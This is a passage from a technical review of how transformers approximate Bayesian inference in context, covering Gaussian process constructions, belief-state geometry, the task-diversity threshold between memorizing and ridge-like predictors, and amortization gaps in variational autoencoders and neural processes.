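Regression with continuous outcomes requires a more complex calculation than counting. In *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*, Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026) set a transformer's weights by hand to perform this calculation for Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the function's values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. A kernel κ(x, x′) gives the covariance between the values at two inputs. With the common radial basis function (RBF) kernel, covariance is high for nearby inputs and falls towards zero with distance, so the function tends to have similar values at nearby inputs.

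Suppose we observe n outcomes $y_i$, each equal to the function's value at $x_i$ plus normal noise with variance σ². The PPD at a new input x is then a normal distribution with mean μ and variance τ:

$$\mu = k^\top (G+\sigma^2 I)^{-1} y, \qquad \tau = \kappa(x,x)+\sigma^2 - k^\top (G+\sigma^2 I)^{-1} k$$

Here y is the list of outcomes, k holds the kernel values between x and each observed input, G holds those between all pairs of observed inputs, and I is the identity matrix. The expensive part is inverting an n×n matrix. Kang and colleagues replace the inverse with Richardson iteration, a form of gradient descent that starts at zero and corrects its estimate u in steps of size η:

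$$u^{(l+1)}(x) = (1-\eta\sigma^2)\,u^{(l)}(x) + \eta\sum_{i=1}^{n}\kappa(x_i,x)\,\big(v_i - u^{(l)}(x_i)\big)$$

Each layer performs one step. The sum is an attention operation, with weights given by the kernel and the remaining errors as values. A skip connection around the attention supplies the first term. The estimate at x approaches μ if v contains the observed outcomes, and the amount to subtract in the formula for τ if v contains the kernel values k. The layers run both calculations in parallel.

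An example with one observation shows how quickly the estimates converge. The outcome is 1, the kernel value at its own location is 1, the noise variance is 0.2 and the step size is 0.5. The exact posterior mean at that location is 1/1.2, or 0.833. The estimates after one to four layers are 0.50, 0.70, 0.78 and 0.81, so each layer removes 60% of the remaining error.

The output of a prior-fitted network is a probability for each of many narrow bins, so the mean and variance still need converting. The logarithm of a normal density at y is μy/τ − y²/(2τ) plus a constant. A feed-forward network only has to compute μ/τ and −1/(2τ), and a fixed linear step then gives every bin a score based on its midpoint. The softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and rescales them to sum to one, removes the constant. For a network with L layers and C equal bins, Kang and colleagues bound the total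 variation distance between the output q and the exact PPD p, up to constant factors:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) \lesssim e^{-(1-\rho)L} + \delta_{\mathrm{MLP}} + \frac{1}{C} + \varepsilon_{\mathrm{tail}}$$

The factor ρ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the slowest-shrinking error that each layer leaves (0.4 in the example). The term δ is the feed-forward network's error in computing the two quantities, and the last term is the probability that the outcome falls outside all the bins. The 1/C term is proportional to bin width, so halving the width halves the term. The depth term shrinks exponentially as layers are added.

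This construction proves that suitable weights exist but not that training will find them, a limit Kang and colleagues state themselves. They also trained networks with 2 to 32 layers and 16 to 256 bins, and the distance to the exact PPD fell as either number grew. It fell roughly as a power of the depth L, which is slower than the exponential rate in the bound. These networks were built much more like the construction than an ordinary transformer is, because the researchers hard-coded the map from mean and variance to bins, apart from two adjustable scale factors, and kept the construction's pattern of zero weights. Training therefore only had to find good parameter values within a given algorithm.

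### Datasets larger than those in training

The iteration converges only if its step size is below 2/(λ + σ²), where λ is the largest eigenvalue of G. For typical inputs, λ grows in proportion to n. In the example above, ten observations at the same location would raise λ from 1 to 10. With a step size of 0.5, each layer would then multiply the error by −4.1 instead of 0.4, so the estimate would overshoot the answer by more at each layer. A smaller step size would make the iteration converge, but for small datasets the estimate would still be far from the answer after the last layer.

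Normalized attention divides the weights by their sum, as ordinary transformers do. With the same ten observations, each layer then multiplies the error by 0.49. The construction also divides the noise term by the sum of the weights, so the forecast still depends on the number of observations. Kang and colleagues trained both versions on datasets of 64 to 128 observations and tested them on datasets of 40 to 200. The unnormalized network's error rose sharply on dataset sizes outside the training range, while the normalized network's error stayed stable.

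Networks with normalization still need depth. Some components of the error shrink more slowly as n grows, and for the RBF kernel the proof guarantees a fixed accuracy if the number of layers grows in proportion to n. One experiment gave 1,024 observations to networks trained on up to 256. Their 90% prediction intervals contained the outcome 84.8% of the time with 8 layers, 87.7% with 16 and 89.7% with 32. In another setting, a 16-layer network did worse than shallower ones, probably because its training failed.

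The proportional rule is enough for this construction, but other networks may not need it. Kang and colleagues point to TabPFNv2, a 12-layer prior-fitted network for tables. It was trained on datasets of at most 2,048 rows but remains competitive on tables with up to 10,000.

*Universal priors* (2026) studies transformers that estimate many hidden parameters drawn from a shared, unknown prior. At input lengths within the training range, they came very close to the exact Bayesian estimator. On longer inputs, their behaviour resembled inference with an α-posterior, which is computed by raising the likelihood to a power α before multiplying it by the prior. If α is one half, 64 coin flips count as only 32, so the prior keeps more influence on the forecast.

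Kang and colleagues also compared a trained network with a Gaussian process on house prices per square foot around Sacramento. They fitted the Gaussian process's kernel settings to the sales data and trained a 32-layer normalized network on synthetic data from the resulting prior. They then gave the network the real sales and mapped the mean and the 5% and 95% quantiles of both methods' forecasts. Because both methods used the same prior, differences between the maps reflect approximation error. The maps agreed closely except in areas with no nearby observations.

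The construction suggests a possible reason for this failure. Far from every sale, all the kernel values are close to zero, so normalized attention divides by a tiny number. In the simple example, with a step size of 0.5 and a noise variance of 0.2, the estimate at the new location diverges once the kernel values there sum to less than 0.05. The trained network learned its own step sizes and may have failed for another reason, such as seeing few isolated locations in training. The errors occurred far from the sales, where the forecast depends most on the prior and a user has the least data to check it.

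### Ordinary transformers on tasks with known posteriors

In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra trained standard transformers, with no algorithm built in, on the two main tasks described in the previous section, a random one-to-one mapping and hidden Markov models. Each sequence in the second task begins with an encoding of the hidden Markov model's transition and output probabilities, so the transformer has to infer only the hidden state. Average entropy error was 0.003 bits on the mapping task and 0.000075 bits on the hidden Markov task. The hidden Markov error rose to 0.0125 bits on sequences 1.5 times the training length and 0.0288 bits on sequences 2.5 times the training length.

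The study also compared the transformer with three other networks of similar size. One was an LSTM, a recurrent network that compresses the past into a fixed-size memory. Another was Mamba, a newer recurrent design in which the input controls how the memory changes. The last had only feed-forward layers. In an additional recall task, each network received a list of cue–target pairs and then had to output the target for one of the cues.

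| Architecture | Entropy error, mapping (bits) | Entropy error, hidden Markov models (bits) | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| Feed-forward only | 1.85 | 0.40 | – |

Agarwal and colleagues explain the pattern with three abilities: accumulating evidence, carrying a belief forward as the hidden state changes, and looking up an earlier item by its content. In their account, transformers have all three, Mamba has the first two, and LSTMs have only the first. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for each ability comes largely from one task. On hidden Markov models, the table's transformer also had about 650 times the error of the separately tuned transformer of almost the same size. Tuning therefore mattered far more than the twofold difference between Mamba and the transformer,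 so the ranking of those two is not reliable.

The researchers found that attention in the transformers' early layers spreads over many keys, while attention in later layers concentrates on the keys still consistent with the evidence. In the mapping task, attention outputs late in training lie along a curve ordered by the entropy of the exact posterior. These correlations are consistent with a step-by-step elimination of hypotheses, but the network might not use these patterns the way the researchers suppose.

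They also report that the first layer's keys are nearly perpendicular, which would give each hypothesis its own direction. The average absolute cosine between keys was 0.052, compared with a reported 0.082 for random vectors in 192 dimensions. However, independent random vectors should average about 0.058, so most of the reported gap may come from a baseline that is too high.

The study's interventions are stronger evidence that the layers matter. Removing any single layer increased the error more than tenfold, and one head in the first layer was far more important than any other. However, the increase in error does not show what the removed layer computed. In a related experiment, the researchers trained a network without attention in its top two layers. Its error was 0.0016 bits at the training length but 1.79 bits at 2.5 times that length. Networks can therefore fit well within the training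 range while using very different algorithms.

### Beliefs in the residual stream

Some researchers have looked for the posterior itself in a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. In a hidden Markov model, the posterior over the current hidden state is called a belief state. If b is the belief written as a row of probabilities, and $T^{(x)}$ holds the probabilities of outputting token x while moving from one state to another, Bayes' rule updates the belief by

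$$b' = \frac{b\,T^{(x)}}{b\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

where **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the new probabilities sum to one. With three hidden states, every belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, used a three-state process called Mess3, for which the possible beliefs form an intricate fractal. They trained a transformer to predict its tokens, then fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in the final residual stream to the exact beliefs. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal.

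Several controls support this result. The fit improved during training, and a map fitted on 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. Shuffling which belief belonged to which input made the fractal disappear. In a second process, many different beliefs give the same forecast for the next token but different forecasts for later ones. Distances between activations from all layers combined matched distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be perfect), but matched distances between next-token forecasts with an R² of only 0.31. The network therefore retained information about tokens beyond the next one.

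*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) notes that two contexts with the same belief cannot affect the future differently, and that contexts with nearby beliefs must lead to similar predictions. An accurate predictor therefore needs to separate contexts whose beliefs imply different futures, but this requirement alone does not determine how a network stores the distinction.

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, studied how a one-layer transformer builds these beliefs. Exact updating is recursive, since each new belief depends on the one before, but a single attention layer processes all earlier tokens at once. They propose that it starts from the long-run probabilities of the hidden states and adds a separate correction for each token:

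$$\Pr(S_d) + \sum_{s=1}^{d}\big[\Pr(S_d \mid Z_s = z_s) - \Pr(S_d)\big]$$

Here $S_d$ is the current hidden state and $z_s$ is the token at position $s$. This sum isn't the exact posterior because it leaves out how tokens combine as evidence. The feed-forward layer then transforms the sum so that it nearly matches the posterior. This resembles Feder and Urbanke's proposal, in which attention accumulates evidence and the feed-forward layer applies a nonlinear map.

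The theory predicts that in Mess3, a token's influence changes by a factor of 1 − 3x with each step back, where x is the probability of moving to a particular other state. For x = 0.15, the factor is 0.55, and the trained attention weights closely matched this decay. Above x = 1/3, the factor is negative, so influence should alternate in sign. Attention weights cannot be negative, so one head should not be enough, and a one-head network did form an incomplete set of beliefs and predict worse. In a two-head network, one head supplied the positive terms and the other supplied the negative ones. Such a specific match is better evidence of an algorithm than a readable belief alone, but it comes from one family of small processes and is weaker for some settings.

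### Does the network use what researchers can read?

Beliefs that can be read from a transformer may not come from training. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained 15 two-layer transformers on four-state hidden Markov models until their loss was within about 0.03 bits of the exact Bayesian loss. Linear maps recovered the beliefs with an R² of 0.93 when tokens clearly indicated the state and 0.78 when they were least informative. But the beliefs were about as easy to recover from transformers with random weights, and a record of the last four tokens did as well or better, so much of the readable information was already in the input. This does not fully explain the fractal that Shai and colleagues found, because their fit improved with training, but it shows that such studies need an untrained network as a control.

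Abdullah X then replaced the activation at a chosen position with the average activation for a particular hidden state, and compared the output with the exact token probabilities for that state. With clear tokens, the KL divergence between the two fell from 0.785 to 0.323, while inserting the average for a wrong state raised it to 0.938. Another test swapped in activations from other sequences. Activations from a different state changed the output more than those from the same state, by 0.227 with clear tokens but only 0.002 with the least informative ones.

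These interventions show that the state-related differences affect the forecast, at least when the tokens are informative. They provide less evidence about how the network computes its beliefs. The label on the activations suggests that the changes were made after the second and final layer, where the residual stream alone determines the output at that position. A more direct test would be to intervene in an earlier layer and check whether later layers update the altered belief correctly.

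The evidence is weaker still for large language models. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searches their activations for shapes like the belief triangle and warns of "tiling artifacts", where several features can fill such a shape by each covering a different part of a shared variable, without representing a mixture of hypotheses. *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) identifies a direction in the activations of the language model Pythia-410M that tracks the entropy of the forecast. On a task with a computable Bayesian answer, shifting activations along this direction changed the forecasts slightly, while shifts along random directions did almost nothing. But removing the direction did not consistently move the forecasts further from the Bayesian answer than removing a random one.

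## Which prior the trained network has learned

A network can update its forecasts by Bayes' rule and still not match the posterior predictive distribution (PPD) of its training data, because its forecasts may correspond to a different prior. This can easily happen when the training tasks are a limited set sampled from a wider distribution, since either the set or the wider distribution could serve as the prior. Forecasts based on the set have the lowest possible training loss, but trained transformers often behave as if their prior were the wider distribution.

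Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) devised the standard experiment in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. A task is a vector w of eight weights. Each example pairs an input x of eight random numbers with an outcome y, which equals w·x plus normal noise of variance 0.25. The researchers drew M weight vectors from a standard normal distribution before training and trained the network on only those. Each training sequence has 16 examples generated from one of the M vectors, with new inputs and noise. The network predicts each outcome from its input and the examples before it. Training minimizes squared error, so the best prediction is the mean of the PPD.

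### Two exact predictors

If the prior is the list of M tasks, the exact answer is an average of the known weight vectors, each weighted by how well it fits the examples so far. This is the memorizing predictor:

$$\hat w_{\text{mem}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} \ell_i\, w^{(i)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} \ell_i}, \qquad \ell_i = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j}\big(y_j - w^{(i)\top}x_j\big)^2\Big)$$

If the prior is the normal distribution behind the list, the exact answer is ridge regression, a version of least squares that shrinks the weights towards zero:

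$$\hat w_{\text{ridge}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top y$$

Here X holds the inputs seen so far, one per row, y holds their outcomes, and σ² is the noise variance. Either way, the prediction for a new input is the estimated w times that input.

The memorizing predictor and ridge regression can give very different estimates, even with only one weight. Suppose the known tasks are w = −1 and w = 1, the noise variance is 0.25, and the only example so far is x = 1, y = 0.5. The prediction error is 0.5 under w = 1 and 1.5 under w = −1, so the likelihoods are proportional to $e^{-0.5}$ and $e^{-4.5}$. The odds are about 55 to 1 in favour of w = 1, and the memorizing predictor's estimate is 0.982 − 0.018, or 0.96. The ridge estimate is 0.5/1.25, or 0.4. For a sequence from one of the two known tasks, 0.96 is the better estimate. But if the true weight is 0.4, the memorizing predictor's estimate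 will approach 1 as examples accumulate, while the ridge estimate will approach 0.4.

The two predictors make the same predictions when the list has enough tasks, but in eight dimensions the list must be very long. After 15 examples, the posterior under the normal prior typically covers a region a few million times smaller than the prior does. Most such regions contain none of the tasks on a list of 30,000, so the two predictors still make clearly different predictions on new tasks.

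### The task-diversity threshold

When trained on up to about 64 tasks, the eight-layer transformer in Raventós et al. had nearly the same error as the memorizing predictor. It was close to optimal on the training tasks but did poorly on new tasks drawn from the same normal distribution. As the number of training tasks grew, the transformer's error approached that of ridge regression much faster than the memorizing predictor's error did.

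The researchers then kept the list of tasks fixed and trained on more sequences per task. This extra training should bring a network closer to the memorizing predictor, and with 2^10 to 2^14 tasks it did move the network away from ridge. The effect reversed at a task-diversity threshold between 2^14 and 2^15 tasks (16,384 and 32,768), above which extra training brought the network closer to ridge. The threshold was the same whether the extra sequences came from larger batches or more training steps.

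Even with 2^15 tasks, each task appeared in about 3,900 training sequences in the standard run, yet the network's training loss stayed above that of the memorizing predictor. Lack of exposure does not obviously explain the higher loss. The network's good performance on new tasks came with a persistent gap to Bayes on its own training distribution.

The network could instead be storing the list imprecisely. Raventós and colleagues tested this by replacing each known task with a narrow normal distribution centred on it, choosing the width that worked best on new tasks. With 2^13 or more tasks, the network had a lower error on new tasks than this blurred memorizing predictor. They also drew the weights from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal. The threshold was again between 2^14 and 2^15 tasks, and they report that networks trained on more tasks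 than this learned the best predictor for Laplace weights. This suggests that the networks learn the distribution behind the list rather than using ridge regression regardless of it.

Model size and regularization both shift the threshold. For a four-layer network, it was only about 2^11.5, or 2,900 tasks, and it rose with added depth or width. Widening the eight-layer network had no effect. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights during training, lowered the threshold but also made networks above it match ridge less closely. These results suggest that memorization is difficult for a network, since the threshold falls when storing the list of tasks becomes harder. The threshold also rose with input dimension, from about 2^14 at 8 dimensions to 2^15 at 16 and 2^16 at 32. This growth is roughly proportional to the dimension, whereas the number of tasks needed to cover the space grows exponentially.

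### Generalization that appears and then fades

Below the threshold, the prior that best describes a network can change during training. In the "forgetting" described by Panwar and colleagues, for example, networks first generalize and later lose the ability. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) followed the process in two-layer networks, with a noise variance of 0.125 and between 1 and 32,768 training tasks.

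By the end of training, networks trained on up to 128 tasks behaved like the memorizing predictor, and those trained on 362 or more behaved like ridge. Networks trained on 182 or 256 tasks ended in between. For networks trained on 16 to 128 tasks, the error on new tasks fell towards that of ridge and then rose again. With 128 tasks, the error was lowest at step 14,700 of 150,000. These networks' predictions on a task from the training list also moved towards ridge's and then away.

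These thresholds are far below 2^14, but the two studies define them differently. Carroll and colleagues sorted networks by their final behaviour, while Raventós and colleagues looked for the point where the effect of extra training reverses. The studies also used different noise levels and network shapes.

Carroll and colleagues explain the detour with singular learning theory, which studies Bayesian inference in models such as neural networks, where many settings of the weights give the same function. The inference here concerns the network's own weights, with the training data as evidence. For large n, the posterior probability of a region of weight space after n training samples depends mainly on

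$$-\log P(\text{region}) \approx n\,\ell + \lambda \log n + \text{constant}$$

Here ℓ is the average log loss of the solution in that region, and λ is its complexity, roughly an effective number of parameters. Since n grows faster than log n, a simple solution with a slightly higher loss can be more probable at first but become less probable as n increases. Suppose ridge's average loss is 0.01 higher than the memorizing solution's, but its complexity is lower by 20. Ridge then has the higher posterior probability until n reaches about 20,000. If a longer list of tasks reduces the loss difference to 0.001 and the complexity difference stays the same, the switch happens at about 250,000.

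To estimate complexity, the researchers measured how much the loss rose when they randomly perturbed a trained network's weights. The estimate for networks that memorized their tasks rose with the number of tasks, and it passed the estimate for ridge-like networks at about the point where the detour first appeared. This supports the explanation, but the estimates stopped rising above 32 tasks, even though memorizing a longer list should require a more complex network. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these networks may not have fully memorized their lists.

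The theory explains the threshold less well. For any finite list, the memorizing solution has the lower loss, so the network should eventually switch to it, but above the threshold this did not happen. Carroll and colleagues consider several possible reasons, including limited capacity, too little training and a loss of flexibility late in training, but reach no firm conclusion.

Later studies disagree about whether the switch always happens. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) derives a threshold for synthetic documents generated from a set of topics. Above this threshold, general in-context learning emerges first and lasts longer when there are more topics, but the specialized solution always replaces it eventually. The delay occurs because the network has to learn the topics from data. With D topics, a vocabulary of K words and N documents of length T, the excess loss of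 the specialized solution is about DK/(2NT). For example, 100 topics, a 50-word vocabulary and a million training words give an excess loss of 0.0025. The general solution performs better until its own excess loss is larger than that of the specialized solution.

In contrast, *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reports that a network trained on more than about 2^8 Markov chains memorized only some of them. A linear extrapolation suggests that it would memorize none above about 5,000 chains. Partial memorization means that a single network can treat some training tasks as known and others as new.

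### A trade-off between fit and simplicity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned the idea of a trade-off into a formula that predicts a network's outputs. They model the network as a weighted average of two Bayesian predictors, one with the list of training tasks as its prior and one with the distribution behind the list. After N training steps, the log odds between the two weights are

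$$\log\frac{P(\text{memorizing})}{P(\text{generalizing})} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \big(K_{\text{mem}}^{\beta}-K_{\text{gen}}^{\beta}\big)\ln 2$$

ΔL is the generalizing predictor's loss on the training tasks minus the memorizing predictor's. K is the complexity of each predictor. The researchers estimate it by compressing the predictor's code and data, including the task list, and taking the smallest file size. They get the constants α, β and γ by fitting the formula to the networks' outputs.

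Early in training, the complexity term dominates, which favours the generalizing predictor. As N grows, the loss term can overtake it, and the network starts to memorize. A longer list of tasks delays memorization because it takes more space to store and reduces ΔL. If α were 0.5, halving ΔL would quadruple the training needed.

The formula closely fits the networks' predictions. Wurgaft and colleagues tested it on linear regression, a classification task and draws of coloured balls from urns. For each configuration, they fitted the three constants once across 11 training runs, and the formula also worked for combinations of training time and number of tasks that they had not used in the fitting. In linear regression, it explained an average of 97% of the variance in the networks' predictions. Wider networks memorized more, which corresponded to a smaller penalty on complexity in the formula.

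The weakest part of the formula is its measure of complexity. Compressed file size is only a stand-in for how hard a function is for a transformer to implement, and in three of the classification settings, the researchers multiplied the size of the generalizing code by five to get a good fit. The formula also mixes only two predictors, so it cannot describe a network that memorizes part of its list.

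### "Non-Bayesian", or Bayesian with a broader prior?

Raventós and colleagues call in-context learning above the threshold "non-Bayesian" because the network's predictions don't match the exact Bayesian answer for its training prior. Wurgaft and colleagues accept the mismatch but reject the label, because the generalizing predictor is itself Bayesian with respect to the wider distribution. They add that a learner biased towards simple solutions may be right to adopt it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that "non-Bayesian" describes the training better than the predictions. The threshold may be a case of "non-Bayesian pre-training", they argue, because a Bayesian learner choosing among weight settings would eventually memorize.

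The disagreement is partly about words, since researchers can find a prior after the fact that makes almost any sensible predictor Bayesian. The broader-prior account is informative only if it leads to predictions that could turn out wrong. One such prediction is that networks above the threshold should keep moving towards the memorizing predictor during very long training.

Wurgaft and colleagues found some evidence of this. In linear regression with 256 and 512 tasks, their networks moved closer to both predictors during training, but faster toward the memorizing one. Raventós and colleagues had based their claim only on the distance to ridge, which also falls in this case. With a constant learning rate, however, the networks' movement toward the memorizing predictor often levelled off early, before they reached it. Lowering the learning rate over time helped in some runs, but in linear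 regression the benefit disappeared when the warm-up period was 5,000 steps instead of 500.

Raventós and colleagues also looked for a delayed switch. They trained their four-layer networks on eight times the standard amount of data, and the threshold didn't move. Below 2^10 tasks, the training time at which a network came closest to ridge grew roughly as M^0.47, but above that no turning point appeared. They took this sudden break as a sign that the way the networks learn really changes. The break is weaker evidence than it looks, because in Wurgaft and colleagues' formula the switching time grows faster than linearly with M, and without limit as the two predictors become alike. This also makes Wurgaft and colleagues' account hard to refute by training networks for longer.

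A sharper test would look at what happens within a sequence. An exact Bayesian with both priors in play would also update the weights of the two priors on the current examples, whereas the formula keeps these weights fixed for each stage of training. The one-weight case shows the difference. Suppose both priors start with equal weight, and compare the single example above with 16 examples at x = 1 whose outcomes average 0.4:

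| Estimate of w | One example, y = 0.5 | 16 examples, average y = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Memorizing predictor | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Ridge | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Fixed equal average of the two | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Bayesian with both priors | 0.64 | 0.39 |

After 16 examples, the evidence favours the normal prior by about 23,000 to 1, so the Bayesian with both priors has switched to ridge, while the fixed average is still far off. Tests on new tasks can therefore distinguish the two accounts, but Wurgaft and colleagues fitted and tested their formula on sequences from training tasks and name new tasks as the next step. Answers from partly trained networks like those in the last row would be good evidence for a broader prior in the ordinary sense. If the answers were instead like those in the third row, the network would be blending two Bayesian predictors without being a consistent Bayesian.

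*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) offers an explanation with no competition between priors. It argues that the network approximates the memorizing predictor throughout training, and that a rough approximation of that predictor is nearly the same as the generalizing one. The one-weight case makes this plausible. The tasks −1 and 1 have the same mean (0) and variance (1) as the standard normal distribution, and the ridge estimate of 0.4 is also the best estimate for these two tasks among those that are linear in y. A network that had learned only the mean and variance of its tasks would therefore behave like ridge. On this account, generalization that later fades is a form of underfitting. This explains the early stage well, but it also implies that enough training should end in memorization, which leaves the same question about very long lists unresolved.

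### Recovering the prior from a network's own continuations

Most of this evidence comes from comparing a network's predictions with those of two reference predictors. This comparison can mislead because different beliefs can give the same forecast, as the coin example showed. With urns, even the full forecast for the next draw depends only on the posterior mean.

Predictive Monte Carlo, a technique from the statisticians Sandra Fortini and Sonia Petrone, avoids this problem by using long continuations instead of single forecasts. Aswadi and colleagues, who used it in their coin experiment, also applied it to urns, Markov chains and linear regression. In regression, a program draws a random input, samples an outcome from the network's predicted distribution, appends the pair to the sequence and repeats until the sequence reaches a set length. An ordinary least-squares fit to the finished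 sequence then gives one value of w. As with the coins, the values from many continuations form the network's implicit prior if the sequence starts empty, and its implicit posterior if it starts with a prompt.

The method works because each sampled outcome becomes evidence for the next forecast. For example, if a network has memorized the tasks w = −1 and w = 1, and its first sampled outcome at x = 1 is 0.5, its next forecast puts 98% of the weight on w = 1. Later outcomes will then almost certainly agree with w = 1, and the fitted value will be close to 1. Over many runs, about half the fitted values lie near 1 and half near −1. With a ridge-like network, they would form a bell curve around 0. De Finetti's theorem guarantees that the method recovers the learned prior if the predictor is exchangeable and the continuations are infinitely long.

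The technique needs a full distribution for each outcome, which networks trained on squared error don't provide. Aswadi and colleagues therefore divided the outcomes into bins and trained new regression networks with log loss. With eight training tasks, the recovered prior was concentrated near those tasks. After a prompt of eight examples from one of them, the recovered posterior closely matched the exact one. As the number of tasks grew, the posterior moved from the memorizing answer to the generalizing one. With 32 tasks, it first approached the generalizing answer during training and later moved back towards the memorizing one. Both the threshold and the fading therefore appear in the posteriors and are not just a by-product of comparing average predictions.

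For the urns, the posterior recovered with this technique after prompts of 16 balls shifted towards the generalizing answer as the number of training urns grew, while the forecasts for the next ball showed no clear transition. The recovered prior is less useful when the list of tasks is long, because a long list closely resembles the distribution behind it.

The results are harder to interpret on new tasks. When Aswadi and colleagues prompted the eight-task regression network with examples from a task outside its list, the recovered posterior matched neither the memorizing nor the generalizing answer. The network may follow some other rule on such prompts. Alternatively, because a trained network is only approximately exchangeable, its forecasts may not be consistent enough with one another for the continuations to represent any posterior. The researchers did not check this consistency and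 know of no practical way to do so. The same doubt applies to using continuations to measure a model's uncertainty.

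## The amortization gap in networks that infer posteriors

Some networks are trained to output a posterior over hidden quantities, such as the mass of a galaxy, instead of a forecast of the next observation, such as the next pixel of the galaxy's image. A single network has to serve every dataset, and the posterior it outputs for a particular dataset is usually worse than one fitted to that dataset separately. This difference is called the amortization gap.

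### Two gaps in variational autoencoders

Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018) introduced the term in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*. A variational autoencoder consists of two networks. The decoder turns a list of hidden numbers z, drawn from a normal prior, into data x such as an image. The encoder takes an image and outputs an approximate posterior q over the hidden numbers, usually a normal distribution without correlations. Training maximizes the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

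$$\mathcal{L}[q] = \log p(x) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z \mid x)\big)$$

The bound equals the log probability of the image only if q is the exact posterior. Let q* be the distribution that gives the highest bound for one particular image, among all those the encoder could output. The shortfall then splits in two:

$$\text{approximation gap} = \log p(x) - \mathcal{L}[q^*], \qquad \text{amortization gap} = \mathcal{L}[q^*] - \mathcal{L}[q]$$

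The permitted family of distributions may not contain the true posterior, which causes the approximation gap. The shared encoder adds the amortization gap because it does not return the best member of that family.

Suppose the exact posterior for two hidden numbers is normal, with variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The best approximation without correlation has the right means but standard deviations of only 0.6. Its KL divergence from the posterior is 0.51 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits), which is the approximation gap. If the encoder also sets one mean 0.6 too high, the divergence rises by 0.50 nats, which is the amortization gap.

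In this example, even the best approximation is overconfident about each number, because the ELBO uses the KL divergence with q first, which heavily penalizes probability placed where the posterior has little. Log loss uses the divergence with the exact distribution first, and the best uncorrelated approximation would then have the correct standard deviations of 1. As Hülskamp and colleagues use the term, the amortization error of a prior-fitted network is measured in this second direction and includes errors of both kinds.

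Cremer and colleagues found q* by optimizing the approximation separately for each image. They compared uncorrelated normal distributions with a flexible family, which passes normal samples through additional networks to produce more complex distributions.

| Images | Approximation gap, normal / flexible (nats) | Amortization gap, normal / flexible (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.43 / 1.44 | 1.34 / 1.41 |
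| Clothing | 3.06 / 1.69 | 4.22 / 4.66 |
| Small colour photos | 14.75 / 1.60 | 37.47 / 42.12 |

On the harder images, most of the error came from the shared encoder. Larger encoders reduced the amortization gap, for example from 4.22 to 3.09 nats on clothing images with the normal family.

The approximation gaps are small partly because the decoder trains together with the encoder and can learn to produce posteriors that fit the chosen family. This adaptation is impossible when a statistician or a simulator has already fixed the posterior.

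Another experiment kept one decoder fixed and trained deliberately weak encoders for it. Replacing the normal family with a flexible one reduced the approximation gap from 1.91 to 0.43 nats and the amortization gap from 43.2 to 12.9 nats, so the flexible family's additional networks mainly made up for the weak encoders.

More capacity can also cause overfitting, which made the larger encoder's bound lower than the flexible family's on clothing images outside the training set. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) accordingly recommends limiting the encoder's capacity. Overfitting is mainly a concern with a fixed training set, and it matters less when a program can generate new datasets throughout training with little compute.

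### What a neural process loses by averaging

A neural process is a network that predicts a function's values from a set of observed locations and outcomes. An encoder turns each location–outcome pair into d numbers, and the network averages these over all pairs. It then uses the average to compute a distribution over a hidden vector, which a decoder turns into a forecast at any new location. The computation grows in proportion to the number of observations n, whereas exact Gaussian process inference takes time proportional to n³.

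*Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (Young, 2026) bounds the expected KL divergence from the exact Gaussian process forecast to the neural process's forecast. The bound has three sources: label contamination, an information bottleneck and amortization as Cremer and colleagues define it.

Label contamination arises because the neural process computes its forecast variance from an average that mixes the observations' locations with their outcomes, while the exact variance depends only on the locations. Observation noise in this average fades at a rate of 1/n, but the function's own values do not cancel, because all the outcomes come from the same function. Young held the locations fixed and redrew the outcomes for a trained network. Between 5 and 1,000 observations, the noise component of the variation in the network's forecast variance fell from 0.015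 to 0.0008, while the component due to the function levelled off at about 0.21.

The information bottleneck is the loss from describing all the locations with only d numbers. For smooth functions with one input, the bound on the truncation part of this loss falls as $e^{-cd^2}$ for some constant c. For rougher functions from a Matérn-3/2 process, the bound falls only as $d^{-3}$, so doubling d divides it by eight.

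The amortization gap comes from the averaging itself. Young gives an example with a single feature, $e(x) = \sqrt{2}\cos(\pi x)$, for locations between 0 and 1. The feature has opposite values at 0.10 and 0.90, so its average over these two locations is zero, as it is for 0.45 and 0.55. But the posterior variance of the hidden number falls from 1 to 0.30 after observations at the first pair of locations, and only to 0.94 after observations at the second. A network that receives only the average has to give the same variance for both pairs, which results in an average KL divergence of about 0.10.

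The posterior variance depends on the squares of the feature, which average 1.81 for the widely spaced pair and 0.05 for the other. With d features, the posterior covariance has d(d+1)/2 distinct entries, but averaging the features gives only d numbers. Second-order pooling averages the product of every pair of features, which supplies the missing entries.

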